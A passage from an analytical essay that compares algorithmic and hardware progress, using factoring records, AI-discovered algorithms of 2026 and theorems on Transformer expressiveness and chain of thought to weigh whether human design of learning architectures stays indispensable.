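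The credit also can't be divided cleanly between algorithms and hardware. Suppose a team has just enough computing power to factor a 120-digit number with the quadratic sieve, roughly the record in the early 1990s. The formulas, without their lower-order terms, then show how large a number the team could factor under different conditions.

| Computing power | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve |
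|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 digits | 119 digits |
| 10,000 times as much | 172 digits | 190 digits |

Changing the method adds 18 digits if the team already has the extra computing power, but nothing if the team changes the method first. The new method helped very little until computers were fast enough to factor numbers of the right size, and it made every later improvement in computers more useful.

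The actual record rose from about 120 digits to 232, which is 42 more than the 190 in the table. The formulas could be wrong by this much, but better programs probably explain a good part of the difference. If so, a lot of the progress came from years of work on the same method rather than from faster chips or new methods.

Thomé has better evidence about this kind of work, but it concerns discrete logarithms, where the problem is to find the exponent x for which gˣ leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime p. The sieve used for this is mostly the same as the one for factoring, and the first-order estimate of the running time is the same. In 2016 a team solved the problem for a 768-bit prime, and in 2019 Thomé and others solved it for a 795-bit one. By their measurements, the 2019 computation would have taken about 25% less time than the earlier one on the same hardware, even though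 the larger problem is about 2.25 times as hard. That is a threefold speed-up (2.25/0.75) in under four years that doesn't depend on better hardware. Thomé concludes that "progress is not about Moore's law", the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

The gain came mostly from many refinements. For example, the team looked only at pairs for which a chosen prime already divided one of the two values, and for discrete logarithms they used a product of two primes instead of one. They also varied how many large primes they would accept in each value. Thomé compares running the sieve to flying an airliner, which has many controls that do little good if set at random. CADO-NFS had about 275,000 lines of code by 2024, after 17 years of development. It seems fair to call this work engineering, but doing it well takes a good deal of number theory.

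For factoring itself, the available figures mix software and hardware. A core-year is one processor core working for a year.

| Number | Decimal digits | Factored | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 232 | December 2009 | about 1,500 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 240 | November 2019 | about 1,000 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | February 2020 | about 2,900 core-years |

Factoring RSA-250 took roughly 2,700 core-years, of which 2,450 went into sieving, according to Thomé's original announcement, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

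Factoring RSA-240 took a third fewer core-years than factoring RSA-768, although it should have been about 2.25 times as hard. Each core-year in 2019 therefore accomplished about 3.4 times as much as one in 2009. Cores surely got faster at this task between the two records, so better software accounts for only part of that gain. The threefold software gain for discrete logarithms, achieved in much less time, thus probably overstates how much better software sped up factoring. The earlier discrete logarithm record may have left more room for improvement.

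Januszewski and Heinrichs separate the effects of algorithms and hardware more cleanly, though on a small scale. They ran two versions of their quadratic sieve on several graphics chips, adjusting the settings for each chip. These are the times, in seconds, to factor RSA-100.

| Chip | Version 1.0.5 | Version 1.0.8 | Gain from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| TITAN RTX (2018) | 219 | 112 | 2.0-fold |
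| A100 (2020) | 140 | 58 | 2.4-fold |
| RTX 5070 Ti (2025) | 85 | 51 | 1.7-fold |
| H100 (2022) | 51 | 29 | 1.8-fold |

Both versions of the program ran about four times as fast on the H100 as on the oldest chip. The software gain was smaller, but it took only a few months of work and cost much less than a new chip. The program was still early in its development, though, and such gains usually get harder to find.

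Researchers can also discover an algorithm long before the hardware it needs exists. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method that would factor large numbers quickly on a quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits. *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number factored with this method so far. Thomé wrote in 2024 that he expected no important factoring challenge to be solved first by a quantum computer for at least a few decades.

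### The 2026 factoring records

The record grew by only 18 digits between the end of 2009 and early 2020, and then not at all for six years. In 2024, Thomé suspected that the number field sieve might not set many more records, because each one took a formidable amount of work for one or two papers and academics could no longer gather enough spare computers. He didn't think the method had reached a limit, and his main message was that it scales.

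In September 2026 the factoring record rose by 20 digits in 16 days. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September, and Cognition published a technical write-up six days later. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's Slovak summary of that write-up, reports that Lu used the number field sieve in a heavily modified version of CADO-NFS that ran the computationally demanding stages on graphics chips. Cognition's Devin AI coding agents helped write and optimise the code for these chips, tune the settings and organise the runs.

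The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, at an estimated cost of $414,000. Choosing the polynomial took 643 GPU-days, sieving 3,813 and solving the linear equations 467. The equations formed a matrix with 656 million rows. Lu estimated that, in practice, sieving took about a tenth of the computing resources needed by the best methods publicly known before.

Early press accounts described a different method. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu had apparently not used AI, and suggested that he had tried primes at random until one divided the number. That search could not have worked because there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes of the right length, and the write-up has since replaced the guess.

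The same article quotes a more useful estimate from Thomé, who expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250. That would be about 8,000 core-years. Lu used a little over 13 GPU-years, so one graphics chip did the work of about 600 older cores. Hardware explains only part of this gain, because the sieve had to be rewritten before the chips could run it, and such chips had existed for years without setting a factoring record.

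The record rose again on 19 September. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of a 270-digit number, which Weis says he factored "with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used idle graphics chips, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Januszewski and Heinrichs, citing a fuller account by Weis, describe another conversion of CADO-NFS to graphics chips, made with Claude. It ran on up to 2,048 chips for ten days and used about 30 GPU-years, which is 2.2 times as much as RSA-260 took, compared with the 2.6 times that the formula would predict.

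Neither record used a new factoring method. The main change was probably that one person with AI tools could do much of the work that had taken a team of specialists. Both men also had access to large numbers of chips through their employers, which solved the other problem Thomé had described. It is therefore hard to say how much later the records would have come without AI, but the six-year gap suggests that few people had been willing to do the work by hand.

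In the same year, Januszewski and Heinrichs set a record for the older quadratic sieve. They factored RSA-155 on 14 July and published their paper in October. The previous record for this sieve was 150 digits, set in 2025. Researchers had already factored RSA-155 in 1999 with the number field sieve. Januszewski and Heinrichs say that the quadratic sieve is the wrong tool for numbers of this size, and that they wanted to find out whether the whole method could run on graphics chips.

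They also used a less advanced form of the sieve than the previous record holder did. A value may have a prime factor too large for the program's list, as long as the program can cancel that prime by combining the value with others. The 2025 record allowed three such primes per value, while the new record allowed only one. So the new record came more from hardware and careful programming than from mathematics.

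One programming error was to keep each running total in a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255. This was enough for smaller problems, but for RSA-155 the best values reached about 277. Their totals wrapped around to small numbers, and the program threw away an estimated 98% to 99.5% of the values it was meant to keep. The fix was to make the totals stop at 255. Januszewski and Heinrichs list more than a dozen versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini among the tools they used to write the software, and say they reviewed all the output.

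### New mathematics from AI

Other results of 2026 came closer to insight. In November, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents working with cryptographers had found cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys in 1,024-bit RSA, though keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Digg's November 2026 report on the announcement says that the factoring result concerns keys in bulk, so it may not help much against a single key. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) puts the reduction in computing costs at 3.5-fold. Its title begins, in translation, "Four billion requests for one forgery", which suggests that the attack is still far from easy.

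An attacker can forge a signature without factoring. In September, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described another such attack, also practical against 1,024-bit keys. Only DeepMind's result on factoring keys should be compared with the sieves. If it did cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.5, the gain would be slightly larger than the threefold gain for discrete logarithms and far smaller than the gain from one sieve to the next.

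The gain could still matter, because 1,024-bit keys are now close to the limit of what people can factor. They are about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896 according to the formula, so Weis's program would need about 900 GPU-years to factor one. Ten thousand GPUs could do that in about a month. Thomé thinks estimates are worth making only within a certain range, and this one is at the edge of it.

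Google also published six papers in November with AI-generated proofs about the number field sieve. The usual formula for its running time had rested on unproven assumptions, mainly that the values it tests are smooth about as often as random numbers of the same size. The papers prove the running time without such assumptions. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) names them as a likely source of a rumour that an AI company had learned to factor large numbers quickly. The proofs are an advance in understanding, but Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger points out in the same article that the papers contain no faster method and give no reason to change the recommended key lengths. The proofs also establish only the leading term of the running time, so they don't resolve Thomé's warning about the lower-order term at practical sizes.

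Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. With occasional human guidance, the model read the literature extensively, reasoned about the mathematics, ran experiments and, after finding the attack, built a program to check it. HAWK doesn't depend on factoring, so the result isn't evidence about the sieves, but it does show that AI can produce the kind of insight that previously came only from people.

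On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The statement followed weeks of speculation. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining claims that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) found no public evidence for those claims and notes that US agencies hadn't named an algorithm either.

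The table sorts these results by where the gain came from and who produced it.

| Result | Insight, engineering or hardware | Human or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic sieve, early 1980s | insight | human |
| Number field sieve, around 1990 | insight | human |
| Discrete logarithms, 2016 to 2019 | engineering | human |
| RSA-260 and RSA-896 | engineering and hardware | human, with AI agents |
| RSA-155 by quadratic sieve | engineering and hardware | human, with AI tools |
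| Cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit RSA | probably insight | AI agents, with cryptographers |
| Proofs about the number field sieve | insight, but no speed-up | AI |
| Attack on HAWK | insight, but not into factoring | mostly AI |
| Weaknesses announced on 5 December | insight, perhaps not into factoring | AI, with an unknown human share |

The fastest published method for factoring a single large number is still one that people designed around 1990. All public records since the late 1990s have come from running it better and on more hardware. Thomé doubts that the strange formula for its running time reflects the true difficulty of factoring, and doesn't rule out a much faster method. He warned in 2024 that "a breakthrough would be mostly unnoticed if the author does not disclose it".

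## What progress in algorithms implies for learning systems

Past progress in algorithms doesn't imply that learning systems will always need human design. The argument for this conclusion is that better algorithms have often gained more than better hardware, that people's insight produced those algorithms, and that designing a neural network's architecture is like designing an algorithm. Each step has some truth in it. People invented the factoring sieves, for example, and on large numbers these saved more work than any improvement in chips could have.

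### How often algorithms have beaten hardware

The best-known example is a production-planning problem that computers learned to solve 43 million times faster over 15 years, according to a report quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. In 2010 the US president's science advisers cited evidence of this kind when they wrote that, in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that the advisers had data on only one kind of problem.

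Sherry and Thompson collected the problems that 57 textbooks treated as important and traced their history through more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, one for each problem, such as sorting a list. They included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. An algorithm counted as an improvement if, in the worst case, its number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier algorithms.

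One algorithm family finds the run of consecutive entries with the largest sum in a list of gains and losses. The obvious method adds up every run, which takes on the order of n³ steps for a list of n entries. In 1982 Kadane found a method that takes about n. It goes through the list once, keeping a running total that it resets to zero whenever it becomes negative, and remembers the highest total so far. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −8, 2, the totals are 3, 0, 4, 3, 9, 1 and 3, so the answer is 9, from 4 − 1 + 6. For a million entries, going from n³ to n cuts the work by a factor of about 10¹².

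Sherry and Thompson compared each family's yearly improvement with that of processors on a standard speed test between 1978 and 2017.

| | A thousand items | A million items | A billion items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families that improved faster than hardware | 18% | 30% | 43% |
| Yearly improvement of the median family | 6% | 15% | 28% |

In the median algorithm family, progress overtakes hardware only when problems reach about a trillion items. In 14% of families, algorithms gained more than 1,000% a year, far more than hardware. Most of these families solve problems that had once taken exponentially many steps. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, compares such a problem to guessing the combination of a lock. Every extra dial multiplies the number of combinations by ten, so nobody could open a lock with 50 dials by trying every combination, however fast computers became.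 Just under half of the families made little or no progress at any problem size. Some of them may already have had the best possible algorithm.

Algorithms have often improved more than hardware, but not in most cases. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because textbook writers probably prefer problems that have clever solutions. Sherry and Thompson also ignored constant factors, but this made almost no difference in the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the actual number of steps. Matrix multiplication is an exception, because the constants in its theoretically fastest methods are so large that, as far as they knew, nobody had implemented them.

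Grace estimates from the performance of real programs in six areas that gains from better algorithms were only 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and a 50-point advantage means an expected score of about 57%. Hardware seems to have contributed around half of the gain, though the estimates are very noisy. Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year in the decades before AlphaGo, and hardware again contributed around half.

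Grace's most impressive case is mixed integer programming, which looks for the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of lorries, have to be whole numbers. Some of its algorithms roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. Fifteen doublings make a factor of about 33,000, close to the 43,000 in the production-planning example. But she warns that people started citing this field because it had improved so much. Competitions are better evidence, since the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. In competitions for Boolean satisfiability, where a program must find true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, solvers improved by only 5% to 15% a year, much less than in surveys that picked their problems afterwards.

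### Whether hardware produced the algorithms

The economist Robin Hanson, who writes Overcoming Bias, found it odd that algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates, because large companies develop chips through highly coordinated research while many scattered specialists work on algorithms. He suspects that better hardware drives progress in algorithms. Perhaps researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms, and faster computers let them test more of them. Or perhaps they already know of better algorithms that become worth running only on larger machines, as happened with the number field sieve. Hanson concludes that governments should fund research on hardware before algorithms, because better algorithms will come anyway, if a bit later.

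It seems doubtful that faster computers drove the discovery of better exact algorithms. Discovering Kadane's method did not require a fast computer. Sherry and Thompson found that researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families during the 1970s and a smaller share in each later decade, even though processors were getting much faster. This decline doesn't settle the question, because the easy improvements may have run out or researchers may have moved on to approximate methods.

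Hanson's explanation is more convincing for chess and optimisation software, whose developers find out whether a change helps by running it on many games or sample problems. Architecture research is closer to this kind of work, because nobody can prove on paper that SwiGLU will work better than a ReLU. Researchers have to train networks with each, and some advantages appear only in large networks. People still came up with the ideas, but they needed compute to find out which ones to keep.

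Hanson also predicted that algorithms that run one step at a time would improve more slowly once single processors stopped getting much faster, while parallel algorithms would keep improving. The replacement of LSTMs by Transformers fits that prediction well, though it is only one case.

### Facts about a problem and assumptions about the world

Kadane's method relies on the fact that a run with a negative total can only reduce the sum of any longer run that begins with it. This is true of every list of numbers, so the method works wherever the numbers come from. The designer of a learning system, by contrast, has to assume something about the world that no proof can establish.

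Sherry and Thompson left out chess ratings and weather prediction because such tasks lack either an exact mathematical statement or a verifiably best answer. They would have to leave out language modelling for the same reason. Its loss function is exact, but nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach on ordinary text.

Ordinary algorithms can also use facts about their data, but a wrong guess does less harm. The essay *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a program that counted how often each English word and each French word appeared in the same pair of translated sentences. With 30,000 words in each language and 100,000 sentence pairs, the program checked every word pair against every sentence pair, which takes 90 trillion operations. The author rewrote it to look only at the words in each sentence pair, about ten per language, which takes 10 million operations.

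The new program is faster because sentences are short compared with a dictionary. If each sentence contained half the dictionary, the program would lose most of its speed advantage, but its counts would still be correct. By contrast, a false assumption built into a learning architecture makes its answers worse. For example, an LSTM whose memory is too small for a text will make worse predictions about it.

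An architecture relies on both mathematical facts and assumptions about the world. minLSTM combines recurrent steps in pairs, which by algebra gives the same output as running them in order, whatever the text. The LSTM's additive memory is mostly a response to another mathematical fact, the vanishing gradient. But convolution depends on assumptions about images, and DeepSeek's special treatment of recent tokens depends on assumptions about text.

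The analogy with algorithms holds for the mathematical parts of learning systems. Mathematical insight should keep its value as computers grow more powerful, and may even become more valuable, just as better algorithms matter more on larger problems. But the history of algorithms gives very little evidence about whether human assumptions about images or language will last.

### The algorithms that AI found in 2026

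Even where the analogy holds, it supports a lasting role for people only if the insight has to come from them. Several results from the autumn of 2026 suggest that it doesn't. One concerns 3SUM, which asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. A related problem, all-pairs shortest paths, asks for the shortest distance between every two of n points in a network, and its textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced only tiny improvements to either method, and many researchers had adopted the working hypothesis that the exponents could not be lowered.

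*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents for the two problems to 1.9992 and 2.9995 with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a question about the product of two matrices, one with N rows and only D columns, the other with D rows and N columns. The product has N² entries, and answering the question requires at most N²/√D of them. Computing these one at a time takes about N²√D operations, and computing the whole product takes at least N², because every entry must be written down.

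The new algorithm needs about N²/D^0.063 operations, provided that D is small enough compared with N. It builds on a 1982 method by Don Coppersmith, which breaks the multiplication into a tree of smaller and smaller ones, and skips every branch that contributes nothing to the entries it needs. The difficulty was to show that this skips enough branches. Each entry uses one endpoint of the tree that no other entry uses, but it shares all its other endpoints with many entries, so the total number of endpoints stays low.

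Breaking the n² barrier was a major theoretical advance, but it saves almost nothing at realistic sizes. For a billion numbers, and ignoring constant factors, the ratio of the old number of steps to the new one is

$$\frac{n^{2}}{n^{1.9992}}=n^{0.0008}=(10^{9})^{0.0008}\approx1.017$$

That saves less than 2% of the work. Halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the new algorithm's constant factors as "enormous", so in practice it would be much slower than the old one.

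Within a week, others had lowered the exponent for 3SUM to 1.962, a computer-checked result listed on Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records. The gain was larger for matrix multiplication. Bill Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that Google DeepMind lowered its exponent to 2.37117 in August and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the best possible, a kind of proof that Gasarch says he had never thought of as an option. The table shows the factor by which each change reduces the number of steps, again ignoring constant factors. Here n is the number of items in the list, points in the network or rows in each matrix.

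| Problem | Change in exponent | n = a million | n = a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2 to 1.9992 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 3SUM, within a week | 2 to 1.962 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | 3 to 2.9995 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Matrix multiplication | 2.37117 to 2.25 | 5.3 | 12 |

Some of the other new algorithms are even less practical. OpenAI found one for satisfiability whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function, which refuted another standard hypothesis. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, calls such methods "galactic algorithms" because nobody could ever run them. According to ChatGPT, which he asked about this one, it tries every possibility unless the problem has more than about 10 to the power of 10²⁵ variables. A chatbot's summary is weak evidence for the exact figure, but Recht's point that nobody could run such algorithms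 doesn't depend on it.

On 24 November OpenAI released an algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best plan under limits that are all linear. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make from limited materials. Efficient methods have existed since 1979, but the number of arithmetic operations they need may grow with the number of digits in the data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. The mathematician Stephen Smale listed finding such an algorithm among the great problems for the 21st century. On 20 October, Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026) still called it an outstanding open question in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, counts OpenAI's solution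 as major progress.

Its practical value is less clear. Huiberts points out in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the programs people use for linear programming contain many special tricks that simple theoretical models leave out.

### What people still contributed

People contributed a great deal to the 3SUM result, mostly before Claude started. Coppersmith's method builds on an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, and other researchers had spent years working out how to turn one problem into another, mainly to show that the problems were hard. Once Claude had a fast method for one of them, the same conversions gave faster methods for many others.

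Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Claude found the missing step in a single session of 16 million output tokens, with no human input along the way. The two researchers then simplified and strengthened the algorithm, and extended it to answer questions about single entries not specified in advance.

The satisfiability result followed a similar course. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote simpler proofs, and that OpenAI arranged for three specialists, including the two who had proposed the hypothesis, to verify and study the original proof.

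Researchers had worked on special cases of linear programming for decades. In 1983 Nimrod Megiddo found a strongly polynomial method for finding a solution when each limit involves at most two quantities. In 2024 Dadush and colleagues found one for finding the best solution in such cases. Others had proved that a popular family of methods, which follow a curve through the space of possible solutions, can't be strongly polynomial for every problem, so OpenAI's algorithm must do something else. All this work would have been in the training data of a model trained on the literature, though that doesn't show that the new algorithm depends on it.

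It's also hard to say how much people guided the model. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the computing time, the instructions or the amount of human steering for another result released the same day.

### How much of the inference survives

The history of algorithms does not show that human design will stay indispensable. It is evidence about architectures only if designing an architecture is like designing an algorithm. In that case AI can probably learn to do it, since AI now designs algorithms that specialists had failed to find for decades. One could still defend a lasting need for human design on other grounds.

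However, AI's success with algorithms doesn't show that it will soon design much better architectures. A proof about an algorithm covers every possible input, and a program such as Lean can check it. Claude used Lean to verify the main results on 3SUM and shortest paths. No such check exists for a claim that one architecture will learn language better than another. Someone has to train both, preferably at several sizes, and a large training run costs far more than checking a proof. This may be one reason the architectures AI agents have found so far bring only modest gains.

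A weaker version of the inference still holds. Insight into the structure of a problem can improve performance more than decades of better hardware, and some of what goes into an architecture is insight of this kind. This counts against Sutton's claim that the gains from built-in knowledge eventually plateau. Schönhage's identity is a very specific piece of knowledge, yet the advantage of an algorithm built on it grows with the size of the problem. Sutton's claim is more plausible for approximate human ideas about sight or speech than for proven facts.

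*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* argues that it is largely a misreading of Sutton to say he favours compute over algorithms. The search and learning he recommends are algorithms too. The 2026 results fit his advice to build "only the meta-methods" quite well. A general learning method and a great deal of compute produced Claude, which could find the specialised knowledge about 3SUM itself, without anyone writing a theory of the problem into it.

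Sutton might not accept this support, since he regards language models as a way of building in human knowledge, and Claude did rely on mathematics that people had published. But people directed the work less than one might expect. The Anthropic employee who started the session had asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and Claude developed the algorithm instead.

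## The ways an architecture could limit a learned system

An architecture can limit a learned system in four ways. It may be unable to represent a function. It may be able to represent the function, but training never finds the right weights. It may learn the function but use more data, weights or computation than necessary. Or it may become so successful that researchers and chip makers neglect better alternatives. More training is certain to fail only in the first case, which is also the subject of the best-known theorems about Transformers.

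### Five cups and a ball

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps two cups at a time. If the ball starts at position 2 and the swaps are 2 with 4, 1 with 4, 3 with 5, and 1 with 2, the ball moves to position 4, then to 1, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 2. Someone who follows the swaps in order needs one step per swap, and each step depends on the result of the one before.

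A Transformer layer processes all positions in the text at once, using only what the previous layer produced. A network with 60 layers therefore performs 60 steps in sequence, whether the text describes ten swaps or ten thousand. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, as minLSTM does with its updates, and so handle 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. But more swaps still require more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed.

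*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that Transformers with a fixed number of layers and log precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Log precision means that for a text of n tokens, each number inside the network has at most a constant times log n bits. This condition is mild, since log₂ n is already about 20 for a million tokens and most networks compute with 16 bits or fewer.

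TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by a certain kind of circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple gates, with one circuit for each input length. The depth must stay the same however long the input gets, and the size may grow only polynomially. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, a program with very little memory must also be able to write the circuits out. The class is still powerful enough to include sorting, multiplication, division and checking whether brackets of two kinds are correctly matched.

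A larger class, NC¹, allows the depth to grow with log n, though each gate has only two inputs. A result David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that tracking the ball under five cups is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, then no Transformer of fixed depth and log precision can give the ball's final position straight away for every number of swaps. Three or four cups are easier because the possible rearrangements have a simpler structure that constant-depth circuits can use.

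More precise arithmetic doesn't seem to remove this limit, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical.

An LSTM does not have this difficulty, because it updates its state at every token and the update can depend on the current state. It only has to store which of the five positions holds the ball, so a fixed set of weights can follow any number of swaps. Recurrent networks that train in parallel often lose this ability. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that several of them, including Mamba, are also confined to TC⁰.

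Merrill and Sabharwal argue that Transformers are in TC⁰ because people designed them to be highly parallel, and that any architecture trained at massive scale will probably have similar limits. This may be too pessimistic, because combining swaps in pairs is also highly parallel and needs only a few more rounds as the input grows. The developers of RWKV-7, a recurrent network from 2025, report that it can track the cups and still train in parallel.

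It is also easy to overstate how much the theorem matters in practice, because it concerns inputs of unlimited length. Twenty rounds of combining pairs are enough for a million swaps, so depth alone wouldn't stop a model with 60 or 90 layers from following any realistic game, though the model would still have to learn the method.

### Is the separation still unproved?

The conclusion about the cups depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, although the theorem that places Transformers in TC⁰ does not. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) still described proving strong lower bounds against TC⁰ as a central open problem.

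The same paper shows why it is so hard to prove that neural networks need depth. For a whole number z, two ReLUs are enough to build a threshold gate:

$$\text{ReLU}(z+1)-\text{ReLU}(z)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{if } z\le -1\end{cases}$$

ReLU networks can therefore simulate TC⁰ circuits. A proof that ReLU networks of any fixed depth can't compute some explicit yes-or-no function without becoming impractically large would also prove that TC⁰ circuits can't compute it.

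Complexity theory moved so fast in the autumn of 2026 that a statement from June may be out of date. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results released by 7 October, has 40 groups of papers on theoretical computer science, but none on whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of handling yes-or-no values. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. So TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ was apparently still unproved at the beginning of December.

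That may change. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the theorist Scott Aaronson is astonished that AI has proved a lower bound for matrix multiplication, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. He now feels that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Fortnow disagrees in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He writes that nobody has a good approach to the problem and compares setting language models on it to sending cavemen to the moon. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't settle the question about Transformers, because TC⁰ and NC¹ both lie inside P.

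The assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ could also be false. In October, OpenAI released a satisfiability algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that researchers had studied, according to Computational Complexity, because it implied many other hardness results. If TC⁰ equaled NC¹, a constant-depth method for tracking the cups would exist, though it might be far too large to use.

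*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves, without relying on any conjecture, that a decoder with L layers needs vectors whose length grows as a power of the input length n to apply L functions one after another. A decoder with one more layer can do this with far shorter vectors. Fixed depth therefore restricts what a Transformer can represent in a single pass, whether or not the larger conjecture is true.

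### Writing out the steps

A language model can use several passes to reach an answer. It can write the position after each swap ("4, 1, 1, 2") and read its own text back. Each new number then depends only on the previous number and the next swap, so a small Transformer can look it up. The number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text the model writes.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute. Their results require a small change to the transformer's normalisation.

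| Reasoning tokens for an input of n tokens | What the Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| on the order of log n | at most slightly more |
| on the order of n | also every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the cups |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time |

Written-out reasoning therefore removes the limit that fixed depth imposes, as long as the model is allowed to write enough. In *Chain of thought empowers transformers to solve inherently serial problems*, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for Transformers that compute with a fixed number of bits per number. They also trained small Transformers on tasks such as combining rearrangements of five objects. Writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy, particularly in shallow networks.

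Reasoning in written steps weakens the trade-off between parallel training and expressive power. When the steps are already in the training text, a Transformer can learn from all of them at once, and it has to go in order only when it writes its own. Reinforcement learning is slower because the model also has to generate the steps during training. Leading models use a lot of this reasoning, as Claude did to find the 3SUM algorithm, so the number of layers in one pass can't have been much of an obstacle in that case.

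The theorems prove only that suitable weights exist. They don't show that a model will learn to write the right steps, or to write them when a problem requires them.

### Parity and longer inputs

Parity, the task of telling whether a string has an odd number of 1s, is the clearest case of a function that Transformers can represent but rarely learn. A circuit in TC⁰ can compute parity by checking whether there is at least one 1, at least two, at least three, and so on, then alternately adding and subtracting the results. With three 1s, the result is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, which means odd. David Chiang and Peter Cholak (2022) set a Transformer's weights by hand so that it recognises parity in strings of any length. But the trained Transformer in Pöppel and colleagues' test did hardly better than chance.

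Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the failure by how many parts of the input the answer depends on. Take a random string x of n bits, and let x⊕i be the same string with bit i flipped. The average sensitivity of a function f is:

$$s(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}P\big(f(x)\ne f(x^{\oplus i})\big)$$

Parity has sensitivity n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. A majority vote is much less sensitive. With 101 voters, one vote changes the result only if the other 100 are tied, which happens about 8% of the time, so the sensitivity is about 8.

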